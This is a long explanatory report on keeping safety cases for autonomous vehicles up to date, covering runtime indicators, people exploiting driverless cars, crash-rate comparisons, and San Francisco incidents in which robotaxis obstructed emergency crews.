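Leading indicators have a different weakness, which is that their link to harm is an assumption. If staff begin to take two minutes to clear a taxi instead of one, the number of blocked runs doubles even though the taxis still make 48 stops a day. The company could add an indicator for clearing time. But if the fire service opens a new station, its engines will use different streets and the 3% in the original calculation will be wrong. The company can't monitor those routes without the fire service's help. If neither organisation has identified the assumption that drivers pull over for a siren, nobody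 will measure whether they still do.

Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that an indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it belongs to is false, and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to monitor them all. They propose "meta-indicators" to check the indicators. One of these detects losses that happened without any lower-level indicator giving a warning. The company would then learn that it had been watching the wrong things, but only after somebody had suffered the loss.

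The power cut causes 400 stops, which barely change the yearly total but push the daily count past 72 almost at once. The taxis are already blocking the street by then, so the alarm is useful only if the company has prepared a quick way to move them.

### From alarms to degrees of confidence

An indicator that shows only whether a measurement has crossed its threshold doesn't show how much confidence to place in a failure rate. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies this as a common limitation of runtime monitors. It can also be unclear which conditions a system is in, such as whether light drizzle counts as rain.

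Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want each claim to have a degree of confidence that changes during operation. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the three shares are

r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

Herd and Heinemann's example is software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives about 0.956 belief, 0.043 disbelief and 0.001 uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty because the test images may not be representative. During operation, each period without violations raises belief a little, but a violation reduces it immediately. They deliberately depart from standard probability theory, which would weigh all the evidence together, because they care more about a prompt reaction.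 They demonstrate the method in a simulated construction zone.

A quiet period can make such numbers look better than they are. If a fire engine makes 100 runs without meeting a stopped taxi, the formula gives a belief of 0.98. But the chance of 100 clear runs is 90% if taxis block one run in 1,000, and still 82% if they block one in 500, so the clear runs are almost no evidence about whether the rate has doubled. Anyone who uses the method would have to apply it to a claim about the rate of blocked runs, not to a claim about whether the next run will be clear.

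### Following a change through the case

Once people know that something has changed, they have to find every part of the safety case that it affects. Kelly and McDermid divide this into a damage phase and a recovery phase. Engineers draw the case as a diagram of claims, evidence and context, then:

1. recognise that something has challenged the case;
2. mark the items in the diagram that it challenges;
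3. trace which other items may be affected;
4. decide how to repair the argument;
5. repair it, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

The repair may damage something else, in which case they go round again.

In the third step, doubt spreads through the case in a direction that depends on what has changed. If a piece of evidence fails, doubt spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it, much as in Mylius's safety case built from STPA. If the context changes, doubt also spreads downwards. Suppose the taxi company expands from the city centre to the suburbs. Every claim its engineers argued for the city centre is now open to question, along with the tests beneath it. The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer then decides which items the change affects and records the reason for dismissing the others.

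Kelly and McDermid's example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that it does: an analysis of the software, which puts the worst-case response time at 2.7 seconds, and a separate set of tests. Engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim, but it is now less well supported. The engineers correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and keep the 5-second claim unchanged.

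The case survived partly because its writers had used two kinds of evidence and partly because 2.7 seconds left a margin. Kelly and McDermid compare this margin to a car's crumple zone, since it absorbs changes before they reach the claims above. Margins and independent evidence therefore help prepare a case for changes that nobody has predicted.

Tracing a change is easier than recognising it. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in train cabs. The safety case assumes that drivers act on it. If it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking, and then the assumption is false even though the buzzer still works. The method also depends on a diagram that matches the real safety case, and it doesn't capture every link between pieces of evidence.

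### Systems that change themselves

So far, people have made the changes and revised the case, but some systems also adjust their own behaviour while they operate. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, classify these adjustments by what they require of the safety case. Their example is a water heater that becomes dangerous if its outflow is hotter than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

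| Type | What the heater can change | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settings that can't affect safety, because a separate monitor cuts the power | The changes don't interfere with the monitor |
| I | Ten control settings, all safe in every permitted condition | The heater uses only these ten and switches between them safely |
| II | Ten settings, each safe only in certain conditions | The current conditions suit the chosen setting, and the heater can cope if they change |
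| III | A neural network with too many possible versions to check beforehand | The heater tests each new version suitably, rejects unsafe ones and monitors its own performance |

The safety case doesn't change during operation for Types 0 and I, but Type II and III heaters update part of it. A Type II heater in a northern town might measure the incoming water for a long time, find that it always flows fast and stays below 2 °C, and switch to a more powerful setting. It then records the narrower conditions in the safety case. If the town later connects a warmer supply, that setting may be dangerous, even though the heater's owner has changed nothing.

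A Type III heater needs an indicator. In Diemert and Weber's example, the heater measures how long its water has been within 5% of the limit (above 85.5 °C). If the total exceeds 60 seconds in the past hour, the heater resets its controller. This is a good indicator because it gives a warning before the water becomes dangerous.

But nobody can show in advance that every version of the network is safe. Diemert and Weber accept this and follow Koopman's proposal that developers do rigorous work before deployment and then monitor the system closely. The argument depends on finding problems while the public is already using the system. That may be acceptable for a heater with a reliable reset, but it is harder to accept for a taxi, because its usual safe response is to stop, and stopping can cause the problem.

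*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It proposes a management system that connects claims to safety performance indicators and partly automates revising the case, and demonstrates the system on a template about models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Research on autonomous systems has since continued in the same direction. For example, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) argues that most earlier work handles one stage of a system's life at a time, and proposes to connect mathematical checks during design, monitoring in operation and later updates to the case. Automation should help find the claims that a change affects.

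### Keeping a record of doubts

Revision also depends on people remembering why they once doubted a claim and what settled the doubt. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers tend to document defeaters inconsistently. The team, several of whom also generated a safety case for each drone flight, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. They used these to design a card with six questions: what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it arises, and how to handle it. The card also has a version number and a status, such as open or mitigated.

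The first case study concerns a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The claim in its safety case is that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines several sensors that can make up for one another. The defeater is that glare or partial cloud can make the sensors disagree, so that the drone switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it. Combining badly calibrated sensors may even make errors worse. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but not every drone can do this, and the defeater remains open. The card gives two figures for how often trouble occurred, two test flights in eight and 15% of 100 missions, but not how they relate.

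The second case study is a DNA circuit that detects the order in which chemical signals arrive, and circuits of this kind might one day help to deliver drugs. The designers had assumed ideal conditions, but in laboratory experiments the timing drifted. They adjusted the DNA strands and the concentrations, and the timing then stayed within 5% of predictions. The card lists the defeater as mitigated, with a warning that temperature and ageing chemicals still affect the circuit and that timing errors may accumulate when several circuits work in sequence. Anyone who later wants to use the circuit outside a laboratory would need that warning.

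Gohar and colleagues present the case studies as a first demonstration and have not yet tested the cards with users. They recommend starting with projects where one team develops a system and another maintains it, because knowledge is most easily lost there. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which engineers record many minor doubts and leave out serious ones to make the case look robust. An outside reviewer who writes some of the cards might prevent this, but a good form can't.

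### More revisions than anyone can review

Frequent revision creates work for assessors. Bloomfield and colleagues note that autonomous systems may change faster than the usual review and approval process can handle. Suppose the taxi company revises its case every month and an independent assessor needs six weeks to check each revision. One assessor would need 72 weeks to check a year's revisions. The company must then wait for approval, hire more assessors or accept a shallower review. A shallower review would encourage the paperwork habits that critics of safety cases already complain about.

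Linked safety cases multiply the problem. If ten organisations each revise theirs monthly and tell the other nine, every organisation receives 108 notices a year. Most will be irrelevant, but somebody has to read them all to find the ones that matter. Ratiu and colleagues suggest that one sign of overload is the same indicator crossing its threshold again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violation. They want immediate contingency measures when this happens.

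Companies can reduce this work by restricting the system first and revising the argument later. The taxi company doesn't need a new safety case to keep its cars off one street for a day. It can also group minor changes together, as Kelly and McDermid allow, provided the remaining argument is strong enough in the meantime.

Wider margins would help most, because they make some revisions unnecessary. If the fire service can tolerate a stopped taxi on one run in 500 and the company has promised one in 1,000, the rate can double without breaking the fire service's assumption. The company would still have to find out why the rate doubled, but it would have more time.

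## Do people change their behaviour around autonomous systems?

The margin the taxi company needs depends on how much its cars' surroundings, which are mostly other people, will change. The assumptions in the safety case may hold for years if drivers and pedestrians treat a driverless taxi like any other car, but people may learn to take advantage of it.

### The crossing game

The best-known argument that people will take advantage of autonomous systems concerns crossing the road. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first but would rather give way than collide.

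A short rule describes the pedestrian's choice. Let p be the chance that the car fails to yield, C the cost to the pedestrian of a collision, and W the cost of waiting for the car to pass. A pedestrian who steps out pays C if the car fails to yield and nothing if it yields, which averages p × C. A pedestrian who waits always pays W. Stepping out is therefore the better choice when

p × C < W, or equivalently p < W/C.

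Suppose waiting takes 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would accept a million seconds of delay (about 12 days) to avoid a collision. W/C is then one in 100,000. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the car fails to yield | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Average cost of stepping out | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Cost of waiting | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
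| Better choice | Wait | Step out |
| People who step out each day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Collisions | One in 500 days | One in 250 days |

Suppose a hundred people a day step out in front of human drivers, perhaps because they are in a hurry or not looking. If automated cars fail to yield only a fifth as often, but ten times as many people step out in front of them, collisions double. More generally, collisions rise whenever the number of encounters grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

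The pedestrians haven't necessarily made a mistake. If the same 1,000 people reach the crossing each day, they lose the equivalent of 900 × 10 + 100 × 20 = 11,000 seconds with human drivers and 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 with automated cars, so by their own valuation they are better off. But if the safety case included a claim that there would be fewer collisions than with human drivers, that claim is now false.

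Millard-Ball was more interested in cities than in collisions. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, the model suggests that automated cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, but that giving way so often would slow the cars and might discourage adoption. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050 for this reason. Human drivers are harder to exploit because they might be crazy or drunk, according to Millard-Ball's comments in the editorial *Dear Reader*.

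The rule depends on what pedestrians believe about p, so they have to be able to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's view that uncertainty about this could make people wait while automated cars are being introduced. Robotaxis with roof sensors are easy to recognise, though, so this deterrent may already be weak in cities that have them.

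### A car that sometimes refuses to yield

In the extreme case, a robot that always gives way may never get anywhere, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. One remedy is for the car to refuse to yield now and then, so that nobody can rely on it yielding. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with 27 people and a real vehicle, a small one-passenger pod.

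Every half second, the pod's software chose between full speed and half speed. It became more likely to choose half speed as the pedestrian came closer, but this was never certain. Each participant made 20 crossings. For safety, the pod moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take very small steps so that they slowed by a similar proportion. A passenger held down a handle and could stop the pod by letting go.

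Pedestrians became more likely to give way as they approached the pod, roughly as the theory predicts. Soni and Fox then estimated how many seconds of delay participants treated as equivalent to a collision. The value that best explained the participants' choices was 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions in real traffic. The pod was slow, the passenger was there to prevent harm, and people may have been avoiding discomfort at its closeness more than injury, so the figure is weak evidence of how people value a real collision.

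Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters. The experimenter kept moving the pod's starting point to make the contests close, so this figure doesn't measure how bold pedestrians were. The analysis also combines all the crossings, so it doesn't show whether people became bolder with practice.

The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are not much evidence, but their behaviour fits what Millard-Ball's rule predicts when somebody is sure to stop the vehicle.

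A developer who adopted this remedy would have to defend in its safety case a small but deliberate risk of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close instead. But if the discomfort is only as bad as losing 3 seconds, it's a weak deterrent. By the simple rule, a person who would lose 1 second by waiting would still step out unless the car kept going more than one time in three.

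### Pedestrians in virtual streets and surveys

Other research on pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how people cross in front of automated trucks, summarises an experiment by Dommes and colleagues in which 30 younger and 30 older people crossed a virtual street. Participants hesitated in front of automated cars rather than exploiting them, starting later and taking longer to cross, which is probably safer.

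The same people accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far lane. The automated car had done nothing wrong, and its logs would record only that it had stopped for a pedestrian. The danger came from the far lane, where a driver might not have expected anyone to step out.

*Wait or cross?* also describes an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, even in risky situations. But in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people, the most common answer, chosen by about 41%, was to wait until the automated car had stopped. Only 30% chose to wait when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians.

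People answering a questionnaire are not facing a real car or a delay, so these surveys are weak evidence of what people would do. The result for the display still matters to developers, because a display that makes people more willing to cross before the car stops also makes them more dependent on the display being right.

### Drivers who merge in front

Drivers have been easier to provoke into taking advantage, at least when they are in a hurry. In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) put 17 people in a driving simulator and had them wait at junctions for a gap in traffic. The gap was so small that taking it would force the next car to brake. The researchers told participants that automated cars drove defensively to avoid collisions, although every car behaved the same way. In one block,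 participants could earn extra money by finishing within a time limit.

| | Merged before a human-driven car | Merged before an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit | 69.4% | 89.0% |

Under time pressure, people were 20 percentage points more likely to merge in front of an automated car than a non-automated one, but with no time limit they were 7 points less likely to. If the 170 decisions made without a time limit were split evenly between the two kinds of car, a 7-point difference would arise by chance about one time in three, so the reversal may not be real.

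Time pressure affected merging more than automation did, raising merging in front of human drivers by 35 points. Because every car drove identically, the difference under time pressure must come from what participants believed about the cars. The experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from meeting cars that actually drove defensively. The statistical test also treats each decision as independent, although 17 people made all of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions suggests.

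Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied this question on a real road in the Netherlands. (Shubham Soni led this study, and Rakshit Soni led the one with the pod.) Eighteen men driving their own cars repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. The same professional drove the Prius every time, but on some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel.

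Participants first watched the Prius approach and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would have pulled out. They indicated significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be automated. For safety reasons, nobody pulled out, so this part of the test measures judgement and not driving.

Participants overtook the Prius, and they cut back in more closely when they believed it was automated. Before the last three automated runs, some participants read that the car was very safe and could predict what others would do. Their average time gap after overtaking then fell from 1.7 to 1.3 seconds, a reduction of about 4 metres at the Prius's speed of 40 km/h. The gap didn't change significantly for participants who read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, perhaps because they could see a person in the driving seat.

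Participants who first followed the Prius and then accelerated past it cut in more closely over successive encounters, which suggests some learning. Those who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. Each participant met the apparently automated car only six times, so the experiment can't show how far the trend would go.

Soni and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the car, how long they took to overtake it or how much room they left beside it. They suggest that people take more risks in front of an automated car because they expect it to keep a safe distance, whereas drivers behind or beside it have to do that themselves. If they are right, the developers should worry most about their assumptions about who pulls into the space ahead. The automated car in the earlier braking example needed an 18-metre gap, and it could leave that gap correctly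 but still lose it when somebody cuts in.

In TRL's *Published GATEway Project*, a British simulator study, drivers at a junction accepted similar gaps in front of automated and human-driven cars, but they pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated. When overtaking, they typically waited for the approaching vehicle to pass, whichever kind it was. The junction findings suggest that people may respond to the mix of traffic as well as to the individual car they are dealing with, which an experiment with a single automated car would not detect.

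### Drivers who follow behind

Studies of how drivers follow automated cars are less worrying, and they show how easily researchers can mistake something else for adaptation. In the Dutch field test, half the participants left more room behind the car that looked automated and half left less, so the average barely changed. The position measurements were accurate only to about 4 metres, which could have hidden a small effect.

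Soni and colleagues summarise three earlier field tests with nine or ten drivers each. In two of them, people followed automated cars slightly more closely but drove more smoothly. In the third, by Zhao and colleagues (2020), people who believed in the technology followed more closely, sceptics left more room, and neutral drivers did neither. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour, but in such different ways that the overall size of the effect was unclear. An unchanged average could therefore be misleading, because a few drivers who follow very closely may cause most of the danger.

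Drivers may also follow an automated car more smoothly because it holds a steady speed, whether or not they know it is automated. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulator that drivers accelerated differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites research in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that a car was automated, but Soni and colleagues cite a simulator study in which marking the car made no difference. The Dutch researchers separated the effect of drivers' beliefs from the effect of how the car drove by changing its appearance and keeping the same driver. Researchers who use recordings of ordinary traffic can't do that.

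*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 63 drivers, recruited through emails to university students. Each drove a simulated motorway up to four times, and the share of automated trucks in the background traffic ranged from 20% to 80%. As that share rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

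This looks like people becoming more careful around automation. But drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level, and when there were more trucks they followed trucks more often. Time behind a truck rose from 8% of following time to 48%. Chen and colleagues found no clear change in how closely people followed either kind of vehicle. In drives where people followed both, 28.3% of the time behind cars was at a short gap, compared with 13.2% behind trucks. A change in the mix alone would therefore take the overall share from about

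0.92 × 28.3 + 0.08 × 13.2 ≈ 27% to 0.52 × 28.3 + 0.48 × 13.2 ≈ 21%.

That is a little over half of the observed fall, and the rest is small enough to be chance. Since all the trucks were automated, the experiment can't show whether people would have left the same room behind ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people on real roads followed trucks more closely than cars, so even the direction of the effect may be different there.

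The same experiment shows how differently people drive when they can't get hurt. Drivers came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead about four times per 100 km, and the simulator recorded contact in 44% of these events. That is about one contact every 60 km, far more than on a real motorway. Average gaps also shrank slightly from one drive to the next as people got used to the simulator. In a study that always presented the most automated traffic last, this could have been mistaken for adaptation to the automated vehicles.

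A simulator can still show which of two situations makes people bolder. But it's a poor guide to how much risk they would accept on a real road, which the taxi company would need to know for its safety case.

### What crash records show

If many drivers were exploiting real driverless cars, collisions around those cars should become more common. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars run by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, with human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024. It excluded motorways and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police.

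Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles. The expected numbers below come from multiplying that distance by the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo hits a car from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
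| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of one another's. This estimate rests on only 13 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from just over a third of the human rate to slightly above it. There is no sign of the large increase a developer would fear if drivers were cutting in front of the cars and braking.

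The proportion of an autonomous vehicle's crashes in which another car hits it from behind rises when other kinds of crash become rarer, so a high share doesn't show that these crashes happen more often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* counted 17 of them among Waymo's 25 most severe crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, they made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, even though Waymo had fewer of them per mile.

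Using reports from every American operator, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang warns that abrupt braking could distort this comparison by making other drivers more likely to hit the automated vehicle, but found no sign that automated vehicles were stationary unusually often in these crashes (52%, against 65% for human-driven ones). This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit.

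*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into 11 types and reports no significant increase in any of them. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were significantly less frequent than the human benchmarks. ScienceBlog's summary of the research mentions a slight rise in Phoenix in other drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind. Waymo's safety page lists 34 front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 57 expected from human drivers, but doesn't separate them by which car struck the other.

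These records don't show whether people adapt. A crash rate depends on both how often people create dangerous encounters and how often the car fails to deal with them. Suppose Waymo's cars fail a fifth as often as human drivers per encounter. A crash rate of 0.32 times the human one would then mean that dangerous encounters had become 1.6 times as common. But the crash rate would be the same if nobody had adapted and the cars failed 0.32 times as often. The difference doesn't yet matter for a claim about total collisions, but it would if the fleet grew and people adapted further.

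Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, so Waymo's cars accounted for roughly one mile in 4,400. Most local drivers had little chance to get used to driving around them. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, president of the institute where Eric Teoh works, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that current data collection couldn't keep up with a large expansion.

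Evidence is scarcest for the crossing game. One pedestrian crash in 50 million miles is too few to establish a trend. The earlier rule of thumb was to use a period long enough to expect ten events, so checking whether that rate had doubled would take about 500 million miles.

### Obstruction and courtesy

Some people deliberately stop driverless cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

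Milder cases are hard to distinguish from ordinary bad driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. Waymo's car hit another vehicle from behind in only one collision, which occurred in simulation. The other driver had cut in and immediately braked, which Waymo called "consistent with antagonistic motive". In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a Chinese passenger says that other drivers dare to cut in because the robotaxi doesn't dare to compete for lanes, but a passenger can't easily tell whether those drivers would have cut in front of a human too.

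The crossing game doesn't apply to saboteurs, because a protester gains from the stop itself, whereas a hurried pedestrian might wait if the car seemed less likely to yield. Protesters can also act together. If 24 of them each stopped a taxi in the invented city on the same day, unplanned stops would rise from the usual 48 to 72, the company's alarm level. If they all chose the fire engine's route, the stops would no longer be independent, just as they weren't in the power cut.

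Most people seem to become more helpful around autonomous systems. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study based on videos of robots in stations and similar places, reviews research in which bystanders repeatedly made room for robots and adjusted their own movements. Some children, however, interfered with a robot by playing with its sensors. Making room keeps the robot moving, but it also means a trial can succeed partly because bystanders, who have no duty to help, are patient.

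Tests in which other road users don't react can make an automated car look worse than it is. *AETHER* (2026), a simulated testing ground, ran four driving programs through the same scenes in two kinds of traffic. In one, other vehicles followed recorded paths whatever happened, and in the other they reacted. Collisions that were not the automated car's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs when traffic reacted, while collisions that were its fault showed no clear change. In the recorded traffic, nearly all the vehicle-to-vehicle collisions that were not the automated car's fault were rear-end ones, presumably because a replayed car can't brake for a vehicle that wasn't in the recording.

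These reactions are programmed and immediate, so they don't show what people would learn over months. But a developer who allows for people exploiting the car should also allow for people braking to avoid it.

### How much adaptation a safety case can absorb

The measured changes are all much smaller than the tenfold rise in the crossing example. Under time pressure, Trende's participants merged in front of automated cars 1.28 times as often as in front of human drivers. In the Dutch test, the average gap that people indicated fell 14%, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, after they read that the car was very safe.

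A claim that driverless cars crash less than human drivers would probably still hold after changes of this size. A 28% rise in merging could raise crashes by more than 28%, since closer merges may be disproportionately dangerous, but at Waymo's rate of 0.32, crashes would have to roughly triple before the advantage disappeared.

The taxi company's contract with the fire service leaves much less margin. It allows a stopped taxi to block a fire engine on one run in 1,000, and the company planned its fleet to meet that figure exactly. If other drivers' behaviour made unplanned stops 1.28 times as common, a taxi would block about one run in 780, and the company would breach the contract even if collisions did not increase.

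If the fire service could tolerate one blocked run in 500, its engines would still reach fires in time. The fleet's stops would rise from 48 to about 61 a day, reaching the alarm level of 72 on roughly one day in ten. The company would probably notice within a few weeks, but it might not be able to tell from its logs alone whether other drivers' behaviour or its own software had changed.

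## Could broken assumptions be found before they cause harm?

A taxi company that counts its own stops can notice a change within weeks. But if its taxis break an assumption that somebody else relies on, the company may not find out until that person complains, and the complaint achieves little unless it reaches someone who can change the taxis.

An assumption in a safety case can be unnoticed or unowned, and the two failures need different remedies. An assumption is unnoticed if nobody has realised that the safety argument depends on it, and better analysis might reveal it. An assumption is unowned if people know about it but nobody is obliged to make sure it stays true. More analysis does little for an unowned assumption, because the people who would read the analysis already know the problem.

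Four real cases, two on roads and two in aviation, have records good enough to establish who relied on the assumption, what broke it and who knew beforehand.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

At 4:06 am on 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a rubbish truck that had stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven round it, but a driverless Cruise car came the other way and stopped beside the truck, blocking the engine until the truck's driver came running and moved the truck. This is the first incident in a 112-page file of reports from the San Francisco Fire Department (2023).

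As in the invented city, a safe stop had broken the fire service's assumption that other road users make way.

Officers added comments as each report went up the chain of command. A week after the first incident, one officer wrote that they had long imagined two self-driving cars side by side at a red light, with neither moving for a siren behind them. So at least one person in the fire department had noticed the assumption before the cars broke it. Another officer called the cars a nuisance and asked a colleague to raise the matter with the city's transport agency. The report ends with a note that city staff would work with Cruise.

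More serious incidents followed. In June 2022 a driverless car stopped at fire hoses lying across a street, then accelerated over them while they were full of water. An officer wrote, "These things are going to hurt someone." In January 2023 a Cruise car stopped on a hose, between a fire engine and its crew. The crew reached the company through the car's intercom, but it took about five more minutes to get the car moved. In March two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it half a block. The transport agency had already cut power to the wire. In April a car crept towards firefighters until they stopped it by putting blocks against its front tyre.

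The file also covers Waymo's cars, one of which blocked a ladder truck in a narrow street that April. An officer told the remote operator to move it into a driveway, and the operator replied, "yes, I understand." But the car stayed where it was, and the truck had to back out.

These reports describe two problems. A car that blocks a fire engine's route breaks an assumption in the fire service's plans. A car that drives over a hose or through caution tape has failed to recognise its surroundings, and its developers should have addressed that failure in their own safety case, whether or not they spoke to a fire service.

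By late April 2023, officers were saying the problem occurred daily, and one suggested a formal letter asking the state to end the programme. Mission Local (2023) reported that by June the department had changed the label on its reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

Neither the fire department nor the city could order the companies to do anything. Two state agencies held most of the authority over autonomous vehicles, according to a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023). One of them, the California Public Utilities Commission, was about to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides at all hours. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson appeared before the commission three days before the vote, and Mission Local put her department's tally at about 55 reports of interference. Slides from the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless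 AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) listed almost 600 reported incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began, which the city thought was probably a fraction of the real number. The companies didn't disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or got in the way of emergency crews.

On 10 August 2023 the commission approved the expansion. Six days later three city agencies filed a motion to suspend Cruise's approval. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) pointed out that the approval set no limit on the area, the hours or the size of the fleet.

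### The regulator's letter of July 2026

The national regulator, NHTSA (2026), publicly raised the problem on 8 July 2026, four years and three months after the first report in the file. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights.

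Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". ISO 21448 uses "functional insufficiency" for weaknesses that cause hazards without a malfunction, so Morrison's wording placed the problem inside the developer's own safety case. This made it harder for a developer to argue that a car which stops safely in front of an ambulance has done its job.

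The fire service's assumption may have gone unwritten for so long because the law gave human drivers a reason to keep it true. As Morrison pointed out in the letter, drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. When a car has no driver, that reason is gone, and so is the attentive driver that the carmaker's controllability ratings relied on.

Morrison gave no count of incidents and named no companies, so we can't tell from the letter whether interference had become more common per mile or had grown with the fleets. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites local media on one recent case, in which a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Morrison also called the trend recent, so some of it may be new, and it would be unfair to conclude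 that the companies had done nothing since 2022. Waymo, for example, says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

Training helps, but it moves some of the work onto the crews. In April 2023, one San Francisco officer objected that firefighters couldn't put out cones or flares at every fire to mark where the cars shouldn't go.

Morrison asked the developers to focus their resources on the problem and promised meetings within the month. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release issued with the letter, says the agency had begun drafting safety guidance and performance standards, though it had not yet imposed any new legal duties.

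Children getting off a school bus depend on a similar assumption, that other traffic will stop when the driver switches on the flashing lights. Reuters reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both looking into Waymo cars in Texas that passed stopped school buses that had their lights flashing.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of the stopped cars with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

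Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends the company a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

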